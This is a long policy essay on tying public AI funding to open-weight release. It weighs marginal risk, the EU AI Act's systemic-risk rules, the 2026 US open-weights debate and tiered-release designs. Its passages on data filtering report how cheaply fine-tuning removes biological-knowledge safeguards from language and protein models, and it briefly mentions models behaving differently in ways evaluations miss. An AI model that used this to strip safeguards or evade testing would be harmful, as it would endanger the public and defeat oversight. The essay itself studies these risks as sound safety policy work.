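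The comparison has to be about the dangerous skill, though, because a model trained on public genetic data could be worse than Moonshot's Kimi at everything except virology and still be the most dangerous open model in the world. The value of s could also fall. A joint report from two committees of the US House of Representatives concludes that Chinese developers' open releases are a deliberate strategy and that "the monetization phase has begun", according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). If monetization leads those developers to publish less of their best work, a public model released in 2028 will have fewer close substitutes than one released today.

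Nobody has a good estimate of q for a model that hasn't been built. It's close to zero for a small translation model, but the laboratory can't know it for a model meant to match the world's best. The House committees warn that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and tests of other models can miss things too.

H is the least certain quantity, and experience could mislead people about it. Suppose one dangerous model in a hundred causes a disaster that does 400,000 of harm, and each of the others does 1,000. The average is about 5,000, as in the example. But after 50 dangerous releases, there would still be a 60% chance that no disaster had happened. If none had, people would conclude from the record that H was 1,000 and that a rigid condition was fine up to q = 20%. The fairly calm record of open models so far fits an H of either 1,000 or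 5,000.

B is hard to measure in the same units as harm. The studies of genes and mice found that easier access increased later research, but they didn't estimate the value of that research. If researchers would get free structured access anyway, B should include only what the weights add, such as independence from the provider and privacy for sensitive data. Anyone who counts only the marginal risk of open weights should also count only their marginal benefit.

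### Who signs, and who claims danger?

Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still depend on selling access to closed models. They can buy their own computing time, so an openness condition on public support won't cause the releases people fear most.

A condition adds openness, and the risk that comes with it, only if it changes a developer's decision about whether to be open. If the subsidy is too small to do that, the condition adds neither openness nor risk. To change the decisions of some companies, a state would have to offer far more.

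Rigid openness conditions also favor laboratories that are more confident their models are safe. Suppose two laboratories plan much the same model, and one thinks it has a 10% chance of being dangerous while the other thinks 1%. The first won't promise to publish, so the state funds the second. If the true figure is 5%, the state has chosen the laboratory that underestimates the danger, and that laboratory may also test less carefully.

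A safety exception would bring the worried laboratory back, but it would also tempt every laboratory to call a valuable model a hacking risk. A review panel couldn't simply dismiss such a claim, because it will often be partly true: a model that is good at programming is usually also good at finding security holes.

False claims that a model is too dangerous to share do limited damage when the models are risky. In the example with q = 10%, if such claims raise the share of safe models wrongly withheld from 10% to 40%, the balance falls from 31 to 4, which is still far better than −150. Each ten percentage points of wrongly withheld safe models lowers the balance by 9, while each ten points of missed dangerous ones lowers it by 25. At q = 2%, wrongly withholding safe models does more damage, lowering the balance by about 10, compared with about 5 for missing dangerous ones. A state can therefore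 give a laboratory near the frontier the benefit of the doubt, but should be more sceptical when the maker of a small regional model says the model is too dangerous to share.

### Do public projects lag too far behind to matter?

Supporters of openness conditions reply, with good reason, that publicly funded models aren't good enough to be dangerous. OpenEuroLLM released its first official model, which has 9 billion parameters, on 3 December 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model*, the team trained it on 1,024 GPUs and published everything, including the training data and logs, under a permissive licence. Its design closely follows Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone looking for a dangerous tool has better options. For projects like this, q is tiny, s is nearly 1 and a rigid condition does no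 harm.

But some programmes are trying to catch up. South Korea wants models at least 95% as good as the leaders, and the European Commission promised that EUROPA's model would perform "at the forefront of global AI capabilities". For these programmes, the reply relies on the condition being safe because they will fail to catch up. They may well fail, but a state that expects a mediocre model shouldn't justify the spending by promising a leading one.

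A public model adds risk if it overtakes the best open model at something harmful, even if it still trails OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The best open models are already within a few months of the frontier.

### Would the AI Act apply to EUROPA?

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that publishes a general-purpose model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture, can skip most of the technical documentation required for closed models. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds the Act's open-source exemptions very limited in scope. She criticises the exemption for AI systems in particular because the Act never defines them precisely, which she thinks encourages "openish" systems. She also concludes that the Act discourages people from maintaining open projects in Europe, which conflicts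 with the Commission's funding of such projects.

The exemption for models does not cover those with systemic risk. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives examples of this risk, such as making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, or losing control of autonomous models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though a developer can try to rebut the presumption, according to Tech Jack Solutions.

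EUROPA's mixture of experts will have about 500 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. 葉 reports that Domyn, the consortium's leader, trained a small model this year on 13 trillion tokens. If EUROPA used the same amount of data and a tenth of its parameters at a time, training would take 6 × 50 billion × 13 trillion, or about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 40% of the threshold. By the same method, OpenEuroLLM's model took about a twentieth of the threshold.

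The computing grant gives a second estimate. The largest machine it covers, JUPITER in Germany, was expected to reach more than 70 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in low-precision arithmetic, according to Helmholtz's *Gauss AI Compute Competition for JUPITER use starts* (2025). Developers usually train at a higher precision, so the relevant speed is about half that. EUROPA's 2.5% share, running all year, would then come to about 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Real training runs might reach a third of a machine's theoretical speed, which would reduce the total to about 9 × 10²⁴. The other European supercomputers would add to this, and failed runs and experiments would use some of it.

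EUROPA will probably finish below the threshold, but not by a safe margin. Training on 33 trillion tokens instead of 13 trillion would bring it to the threshold, and later fine-tuning also counts toward the total. Domyn is also building a large supercomputer of its own with Nvidia and the United Arab Emirates, which could add computing time. If EUROPA didn't use a mixture of experts, it would need about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the grant could supply.

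A model trained below the compute threshold could still face the stricter rules, because the Commission can also classify models by their capabilities. The Act's description of systemic risk covers the most advanced models of the day, and the Commission has promised that EUROPA will be one of them. If it is, the consortium will find it hard to argue for the lighter rules. If it falls short, it will probably keep the exemption, and the Act won't require the consortium to test whether the model could help with weapons or hacking before publishing it.

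The harder case is a model that does count as a systemic risk. CINECA listed full compliance with the AI Act and open weights in the same line of EUROPA's requirements, but the two could conflict, because the surest way to reduce the risk of a dangerous model is not to publish it. The Act would take precedence over the contract, since a contract can't excuse anyone from the law. But the Act doesn't say at what point publishing becomes unlawful, so the consortium would have to decide for itself whether the law had overridden its promise to publish the weights.

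Some of the Act's duties also make little sense for published weights. A developer can't report a serious incident on a stranger's computer if it never hears about the incident. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

### The American argument over open weights

The US debate in 2026 has been about whether to restrict open weights, and hardly anyone has discussed requiring them. It began in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. A White House official said that Moonshot had distilled K3 from Anthropic's Fable 5, meaning that it had trained K3 on Fable 5's answers. Reports followed that some officials wanted to limit the use of such models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026) reports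 that the Commerce Department had considered blocking Chinese companies' models in 2025.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led the response. The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft and Meta also signed, argues that open weights lower costs, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. It also argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that outside researchers can find flaws a closed company would miss. It admits that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that altered versions are hard to trace, but it asks Washington to avoid "premature restrictions".

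The signatories also want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing time and to invest in shared datasets, but they don't suggest that recipients should publish anything in return. People can defend the freedom to publish weights and still dislike being required to, and a company such as Microsoft, which builds on both open and closed models, has reason to prefer having the choice.

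Google and OpenAI signed a few days later, which left Anthropic as the only leading lab that hadn't. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had never advocated a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also thinks that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

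Amodei wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He disputes the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders. He fears that in biology an attacker might quickly make a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while a defence would take years. In the worked example's terms, he thinks H could be very large, and he wants tests to determine q.

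Critics weren't convinced. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, adds in his headline that the company "Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". He has a point insofar as the same test treats open and closed models differently. A closed model that does badly may still pass once its developer adds filters, which wouldn't help an open one. But this difference is real, so a test should account for it.

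David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, objected to what he called "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices where drivers queue for licences. Fortune (2026) reported that he predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China. The worry about waits is reasonable for private companies but weaker for a model the state is paying for, because the state already decides when the laboratory gets its GPUs and could book the testers at the same time.

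Each side's position matches its commercial interests. Closed laboratories stand to benefit from stricter scrutiny of open models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes, while Nvidia sells chips to the people who run downloaded models. These interests don't make either side wrong.

In *Supporting Choice in the AI Model Ecosystem* (2026), the Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for enterprise software companies, wants governments to "tie responsibility to conduct, not release", meaning that the law should focus on how an organisation uses a model, not on whether its weights are open. Such rules reach a bank or an airline but not an anonymous criminal. Under an openness condition, the state itself requires the release, so it can hardly treat release as none of its concern. BSA does accept some limits, and in July it supported narrow safeguards for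 frontier models that threaten national security (BSA, 2026).

Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that there was still no general ban on these models by mid-October. The US government was relying on limits on government purchasing and on support for American competitors. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that in November the House committees criticised Airbnb, DoorDash and the owner of the coding tool Cursor for using Chinese open models, and compared the trend to the spread of Huawei equipment in American telephone networks. The committees' first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". A bill that Congress advanced in September would also promote American open models (The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026)).

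This policy could change the calculation a good deal, because it aims to produce an American open model that overtakes Kimi, and such a model would have no open substitute. A model that trailed Kimi would add little risk, since criminals can already download Kimi. If Congress paid for a model that overtook Kimi and required open weights in return, s would be high when the laboratory signed the agreement but much lower by the time it published the weights.

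The laboratory might also get contradictory orders. In August, two months after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic's models, a group of senators complained that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable" and would push customers towards Chinese open models (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026). If the department sent the laboratory a similar order a week before its contract required it to publish, the laboratory would have to obey and could argue with the funding agency about the contract. If the order came a week after publication, it would achieve almost nothing.

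## How could a condition return value to the public and still hold back dangerous models?

A laboratory that has promised to publish a model and then learns that the model is dangerous needs another way to return value to the public. Four questions help compare the options: what the public gets, whether the laboratory can hold back a dangerous model, whether the state can check compliance, and whether a recipient can game the rule. A duty to publish weights without exception does well on public benefit and ease of checking, but it doesn't let the laboratory hold back a dangerous model.

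| Design | What the public gets | Can a dangerous model stay private? | Can the state check? | Easiest way to game it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price falls with openness | An open model, or cash | Yes, if the laboratory can pay | Easily | Claim the discount with a restrictive licence |
| Tiered release | Weights of the safer models | Yes, if the tests are good | Only with expert testers | Submit a weaker version for testing |
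| Findings instead of weights | Papers, code, test results | Yes | Existence easily, quality with difficulty | Write a vague paper |
| Structured access | Use and study of the model | Yes | Fairly easily, from usage records | Approve users slowly, turn away critics |
| Delayed release | Weights, later | Only if the delay can become a refusal | Easily | Keep extending the delay |
| Screened training data | Weights without some knowledge | Partly | Only by inspecting the data | Screen lightly |
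| Free public use | A running service | Yes | Easily | Offer an old model |
| Revenue share or equity | Money | Yes | From the accounts | Move sales to a sister company |

### Charging less for more openness

South Korea and the US Department of Energy already tie the price of public support to openness, but a single price doesn't distinguish between publishing documentation, code and weights. Suppose the state charges $2 per GPU-hour, then takes off 50 cents for publishing documentation and test results, 50 cents for the training code and $1 for the weights. A laboratory that uses a million GPU-hours and publishes everything except the weights pays $1 million. The public gets the safer parts without anyone having to decide whether the model is dangerous.

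A laboratory that withholds a model for safety pays the same charge as one that withholds it for profit. A university group that withheld a model because it was good at hacking would owe $1 million that it doesn't have, and might publish the weights to avoid the bill. The state should therefore waive the charge when an independent judge agrees that the model is dangerous. It should also list the licences that earn the discount, or companies will claim it for weights that nobody may use commercially.

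The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, suggests a milder incentive in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. Applicants to the EU's AI Factories, its public computing centres, would get preferential treatment if they planned an open-source approach. The think tank opposes blanket mandates to buy open models, since closed ones will probably stay better for many uses. Preferential treatment would reward a plan for a model that nobody has tested yet, so a second decision on whether to release the model openly is needed once it exists.

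### Who sets the tiers, and who tests?

*Beyond the Binary*, from the same think tank, proposes such a second decision, which would grant openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Most models would stay fully open. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, approved researchers could download it, and others could experiment with it in a sandbox without getting the weights.

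AI safety institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, would lead the work on thresholds and tests. Specialists in fields such as chemical weapons would help, and security agencies could contribute knowledge from classified sources. This division of labour seems sensible, but the institutes have different priorities. In 2025 the think tank saw strong commitment to frontier safety in Britain, more interest in particular applications in Singapore, and an uncertain future for the American institute.

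Specialists also differ on how serious the risks are. *Beyond the Binary* contrasts two reports on biological misuse. One, from the US National Academies, concentrated on specialised design tools and raised fairly little concern, while the other, from the research organisation RAND, examined general language models and raised much more. The choice of experts will therefore partly determine where the threshold falls.

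The most detailed scheme is the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI, a safety organisation in Beijing. It sorts models into three zones. Under it, developers should publish the full weights of green models, limit yellow models to staged release, hosted access or downloads for approved users, and suspend the release of red models. They should set a lower danger threshold for open weights than for hosted models, because they can't add safeguards to open weights after release. They should also test what a model can do after someone has stripped its safeguards and fine-tuned it for harm. Models well below the frontier need only simplified checks.

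The framework's weak point is how it draws the line between zones. It borrows red lines for fields such as hacking and biology, but leaves the margin of safety to a "holistic judgment" about who might misuse the model, what it can do, where people will run it and how well society could cope. A careful company can work with that, but a funder would struggle to enforce it because two reviewers could, in good faith, put the same model in different zones.

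A fixed capability score would be easier to enforce, but it would treat some models wrongly. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that two equally capable models may deserve different release policies if only one has a substitute or if one is more useful to defenders. Testers can check for substitutes by running the same tests on the new model and the best open models, but they would have to use their judgment to assess the new model's value to defenders.

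Developers will try to get their models placed in a lower tier. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* puts a system in the higher tier if its capabilities belong there, even if its maker declares it to be for education. A developer could also submit an early version for testing and then publish a stronger one, so any material change to the training, tools or model should trigger a new test.

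Governments haven't settled what to do after a bad result. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), official bodies accept that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards, yet they have no clear mechanism for doing it. A funding contract could provide that mechanism for models the state pays for.

### Findings, access or delay

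The EU's first AI contest let winners publish their findings instead of releasing their models. This is very safe, and the state can easily check that a paper exists, but a company could comply with ten vague pages. The state can prevent this by requiring the paper to include the training code, a description of the data, the computing time used, and all test results, including the bad ones. For a biological model, the method itself may be hazardous, so someone qualified should review the paper before publication.

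Structured access gives the public more, because outsiders can use the model and check claims about it. Some researchers also need to see or change the numbers inside a model as it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American facility, already lets them do this remotely with open-weight models, according to Tan and colleagues. A similar facility could host a model whose weights nobody else receives. That would weaken the research argument for compulsory release, though it wouldn't help a hospital that can't send its records to an outside facility.

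A laboratory that controls access to its model can approve requests slowly, refuse its critics or change the model without telling users. Tan and colleagues complain that auditors who use a company's service often can't tell which version they are testing. A public body should therefore run the machines, approve the users and keep the tested version unchanged, much as the NIH manages access to its genetic data.

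Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but delayed releasing the weights until 28 August. The company said the model had become better at finding security holes than planned and that it wanted to harden it first, according to *GLM-5.3* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick. Security partners tested the model in controlled settings, and Z.ai then widened access before publishing the weights. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

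The two-week delay gave some defenders a useful head start, but it was short and didn't make the weights safe. Two of the protections Z.ai described, screening risky requests and monitoring the model's work, operate only where somebody chooses to run them. By Z.ai's own figures, reported by KIberblick, the model scored 54.4 on a test of exploiting security holes, compared with 24.4 for its predecessor. Outside testers still found the published model unusually good at complex attacks.

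### Can a developer take the danger out first?

Ideally, a laboratory would remove whatever made its model dangerous and publish the rest. Refusals that a developer adds at the end of training are easy to remove, so researchers have tried to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text, and tried to filter out knowledge related to biological weapons. They used another model to compile a list of telltale terms from about 24,000 documents, and treated any training document with at least two of these terms as suspect. The strictest filter discarded every suspect document, 8.4% of those in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the suspect documents from the final phase and restored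 the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

It is surprisingly hard to measure what a model doesn't know. On the standard multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The team removed the questions that models could guess from the options alone, and built another version that hid the options. On the version without options, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and they showed no loss of general ability.

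Then the team attacked its own models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the material that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But if the researchers put a relevant passage in the question, a filtered model could use it. Adding a second safeguard blocked this, but no combination withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

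Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that a run of ten thousand steps costs about $50 in rented chips, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. The cost rises with the size of the model. For a model 100 times larger, processing the same amount of text might cost $5,000, which would deter a casual attacker but not an organised gang. The attacker also needs some skill and the right data. The Centre for Future Generations thinks specialised datasets are often harder to get than models, so guarding the data may matter as much as filtering it.

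Researchers have since tried three other methods:

- Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their largest filtered model knew about as much medicine as an unfiltered one trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30.
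- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered documents and also interrupted training every so often to make the model worse at medical text. In a model with a billion parameters, an attacker then needed 20 times as much text to restore the lost knowledge as after filtering alone.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes training a model so that the unwanted knowledge gathers in parameters that the developer can delete. This resisted fine-tuning about as well as strict filtering did.

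The factor of 20 is an increase from about 100,000 tokens to 2 million, which is still a small job. But the factor grew steadily with model size, from three in the smallest model. Nobody has published such a test on a model anywhere near the frontier.

The third method suits an openness condition best. Maiwald and colleagues note that it can produce two models, one with the dangerous capability and one without. A laboratory could publish the model without the capability and offer the other through structured access.

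Casper and colleagues doubt that filtering can separate offensive hacking from defence, and Moonshot's modest results with Kimi K3.1 Pro support that doubt. Filtering is also hard to do well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls experiments on curating training data expensive and error-prone, which is a problem for a small public project.

Filtering also raises a political objection, because a state that can make a laboratory filter out virology can make it filter out accounts of a massacre too. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use safety techniques, warns that filtering lets people suppress chosen information. An openness contract should therefore name a few narrow hazards to filter and require the laboratory to publish the categories it removed.

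### Returns other than release

Tan and colleagues want states to pay for running models, and a small counterpart already exists. The Public AI Inference Utility, a non-profit, lets people use models such as Switzerland's Apertus for free, with computing time from donors in several countries.

A contract could require something similar of the laboratory. Running one machine with eight GPUs for the public for a year would use about 70,000 GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, that is worth $140,000, or 7% of the value of the laboratory's million free hours. One machine would serve some research groups and a few public offices but not a country's schools, so a national service would cost much more.

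A free service can also disappear. Tan and colleagues mention that Alibaba withdrew free access to its coding tool Qwen Code in April 2026, so the contract would have to specify the version, the capacity and the number of years. Tan and colleagues also take seriously the objection that public bodies run technology projects badly, and reply that the state can fund non-profits instead. That helps with hiring and speed, but the service would still need funding after launch.

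Returning money is simpler. A share of revenue, as Chan and colleagues proposed for training data, pays out only if the model earns something. Equity is harder to avoid, because the state owns part of whatever the company is worth. But universities have no shares to give, and a state that owns a tenth of a company may be tempted to go easy on a dangerous model if it is profitable.

The best precedent for payment in kind is the World Health Organization's pandemic influenza framework. In 2007 Indonesia was refusing to share bird flu samples because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. Under the framework, adopted in 2011, a vaccine maker that wants samples signs a contract choosing at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine it makes in a pandemic, reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price, or licensing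 manufacturers in developing countries. Companies also help fund the laboratory network every year.

The public mostly gets vaccine in return, and a company can meet its duty without publishing how it makes it. A laboratory could choose from a similar list: weights, a tenth of its serving capacity, a permanent licence for public hospitals, or a share of revenue. If its model turned out to be dangerous, it would choose something other than the weights. Companies will pick whatever costs them least, so the state should make the options roughly equal in value. The vaccine promises have never been tested in practice, because they apply only in a flu pandemic and the last one was in 2009, but a state can test a promise of AI access in the first month.

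### Catching those who break the rules

The simplest duties in open-source licensing are to include the licence text and preserve the required notices, and both are easy to check. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. Of the models labelled with a standard permissive licence, 95.8% lacked the licence text, without which users may have no clear legal right to the model. Even when a model came with the proper notices, only 5.75% of applications preserved them. The study used software to find these gaps automatically, so a funder could run the same check on publication day and hold back the last payment until the missing files were added.

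A licence can forbid harmful uses of a model, but it is hard to check whether users obey. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found that about 12% of licensed models on Hugging Face forbade particular uses, such as creating malware, while 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. The paper describes the tools for tracking whether users obey these restrictions as "severely lacking", so a state shouldn't release a model that has failed its tests just because its licence bans harmful uses.

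Openwashing is easier to prevent. The contract can list the files that the laboratory must deliver and avoid the word "open". Someone must then check the quality of the files, and Tan and colleagues suggest making auditor access a condition of public funding.

Taking support back, known as clawback, works better for money than for computing time. If a start-up uses its million hours and then breaks its promise, the state can bill it for $2 million, but the start-up may be unable to pay. The state takes less risk if it hands out the hours in instalments and keeps some until the start-up delivers. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, recommend linking funding and renewal to regular reports on outcomes. Those reports would also show whether anybody uses the published model.

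A laboratory should face a heavier penalty for publishing weights it was supposed to hold back than for publishing late. A late publication can be remedied, but a release of weights can't be undone, so that violation should cost the laboratory the whole grant and any chance of another.

### A clause in plain words

The numbers in this sketch are illustrative.

1. The default duty: within 60 days of finishing a model, the laboratory publishes the weights, the training code, the test results and a description of the data, under a licence from an agreed list.
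2. The test: a short first check compares the model with existing open ones and looks for unusual training data. If it trails them at everything dangerous, the laboratory publishes. Otherwise, testers whom the laboratory didn't choose examine it for hacking, biological and chemical risks, with tools attached and after trying to fine-tune it for harm. It fails if it would give people substantially more help with serious harm than they can already get.
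3. The judge: a panel of five people with no stake in the laboratory or its rivals decides. Publishing a model that failed a test takes four votes, and silence counts as a no.
4. The fallback return: if the panel holds the weights, the laboratory has not broken the contract. It publishes the findings that the panel clears, and approved researchers and defenders get free access for two years on machines that the funder pays for. It also pays 5% of its revenue from the model until it has repaid the value of its computing time.
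5. The deadline and appeal: the panel decides within 45 days. The laboratory or an outside research group may appeal once, to different people, and the weights stay private meanwhile. The panel reviews every held model after six months, or sooner if an equally capable open model appears.

A laboratory may also keep a model private after the panel has cleared it, if it pays the full $2 million for its computing time. This lets a developer hold back a model when it thinks the panel has missed a danger. It also reduces the temptation to invent a danger, since a company that wants secrecy for commercial reasons can pay for it instead. Inventing a danger might still save the company money if the model earned little, so the testers have to check its claims independently.

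### Three models under the clause

Suppose first that the laboratory uses the million hours to train a small language model for Baltic languages. The first check takes a few days and shows the model is well behind existing open ones, so the laboratory publishes on time and the panel never meets. Supporters of openness might object that the state has created an office that could tighten its rules later. Safety critics might object that a quick check could miss an unusual skill, which is why the check also covers the training data. Neither objection seems strong enough to change the result.

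Now suppose the model is near the frontier and completes six of 13 simulated cyberattacks, twice as many as GLM-5.3 did in tests by the security firm Irregular. The panel withholds the weights. Security firms and the people who maintain widely used software get access to the model, without the refusals that left Hugging Face looking for help during an attack. Eight months later, another company's open model also completes six, and the panel votes to release the weights.

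Open-model advocates would reply that the delay mostly hurt honest people. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* raises the question of whether access controls constrain the actors of most concern. If capable attackers already have something as good, the panel should learn this from its comparison and release sooner. Safety critics would object to the release itself. If a model can be released whenever it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, a series of acceptable releases can add up to a large increase in risk, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges. The panel could limit this by comparing each model with both current open models and those from a year earlier.

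The hardest case is a biological design model. Suppose the laboratory trains a protein model with only three billion parameters on data that includes viral proteins, to help design vaccines. A threshold based on size or general ability would not flag it. The clause does, because its first check covers the data and its tests cover biology.

The laboratory offers to publish a second version, trained without viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models of up to three billion parameters this way. The filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at tasks involving viruses and about as good at everything else, but restoring the lost performance cost no more than about $80. Most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Predictions about mutations in the flu family hardly changed, possibly because the unfiltered models weren't very good at those.

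The panel should therefore judge the filtered version after a tester has spent $80 on it. The panel might still approve the release if people could bring an existing open protein model to the same level for the same money. The laboratory might also try locking the weights so that fine-tuning recovers less, a technique that *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes for genomic models. The testers would have to attack the locked version too.

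Vaccine researchers in poorer countries would object to having to ask a panel abroad for the full model. A similar complaint led to the influenza framework. Giving them seats on the panel and guaranteed access would help. Safety critics would point out that structured access protects the weights but doesn't stop approved users from sharing the results. A protein designed by the model is a short string of letters that a user can send to anyone.
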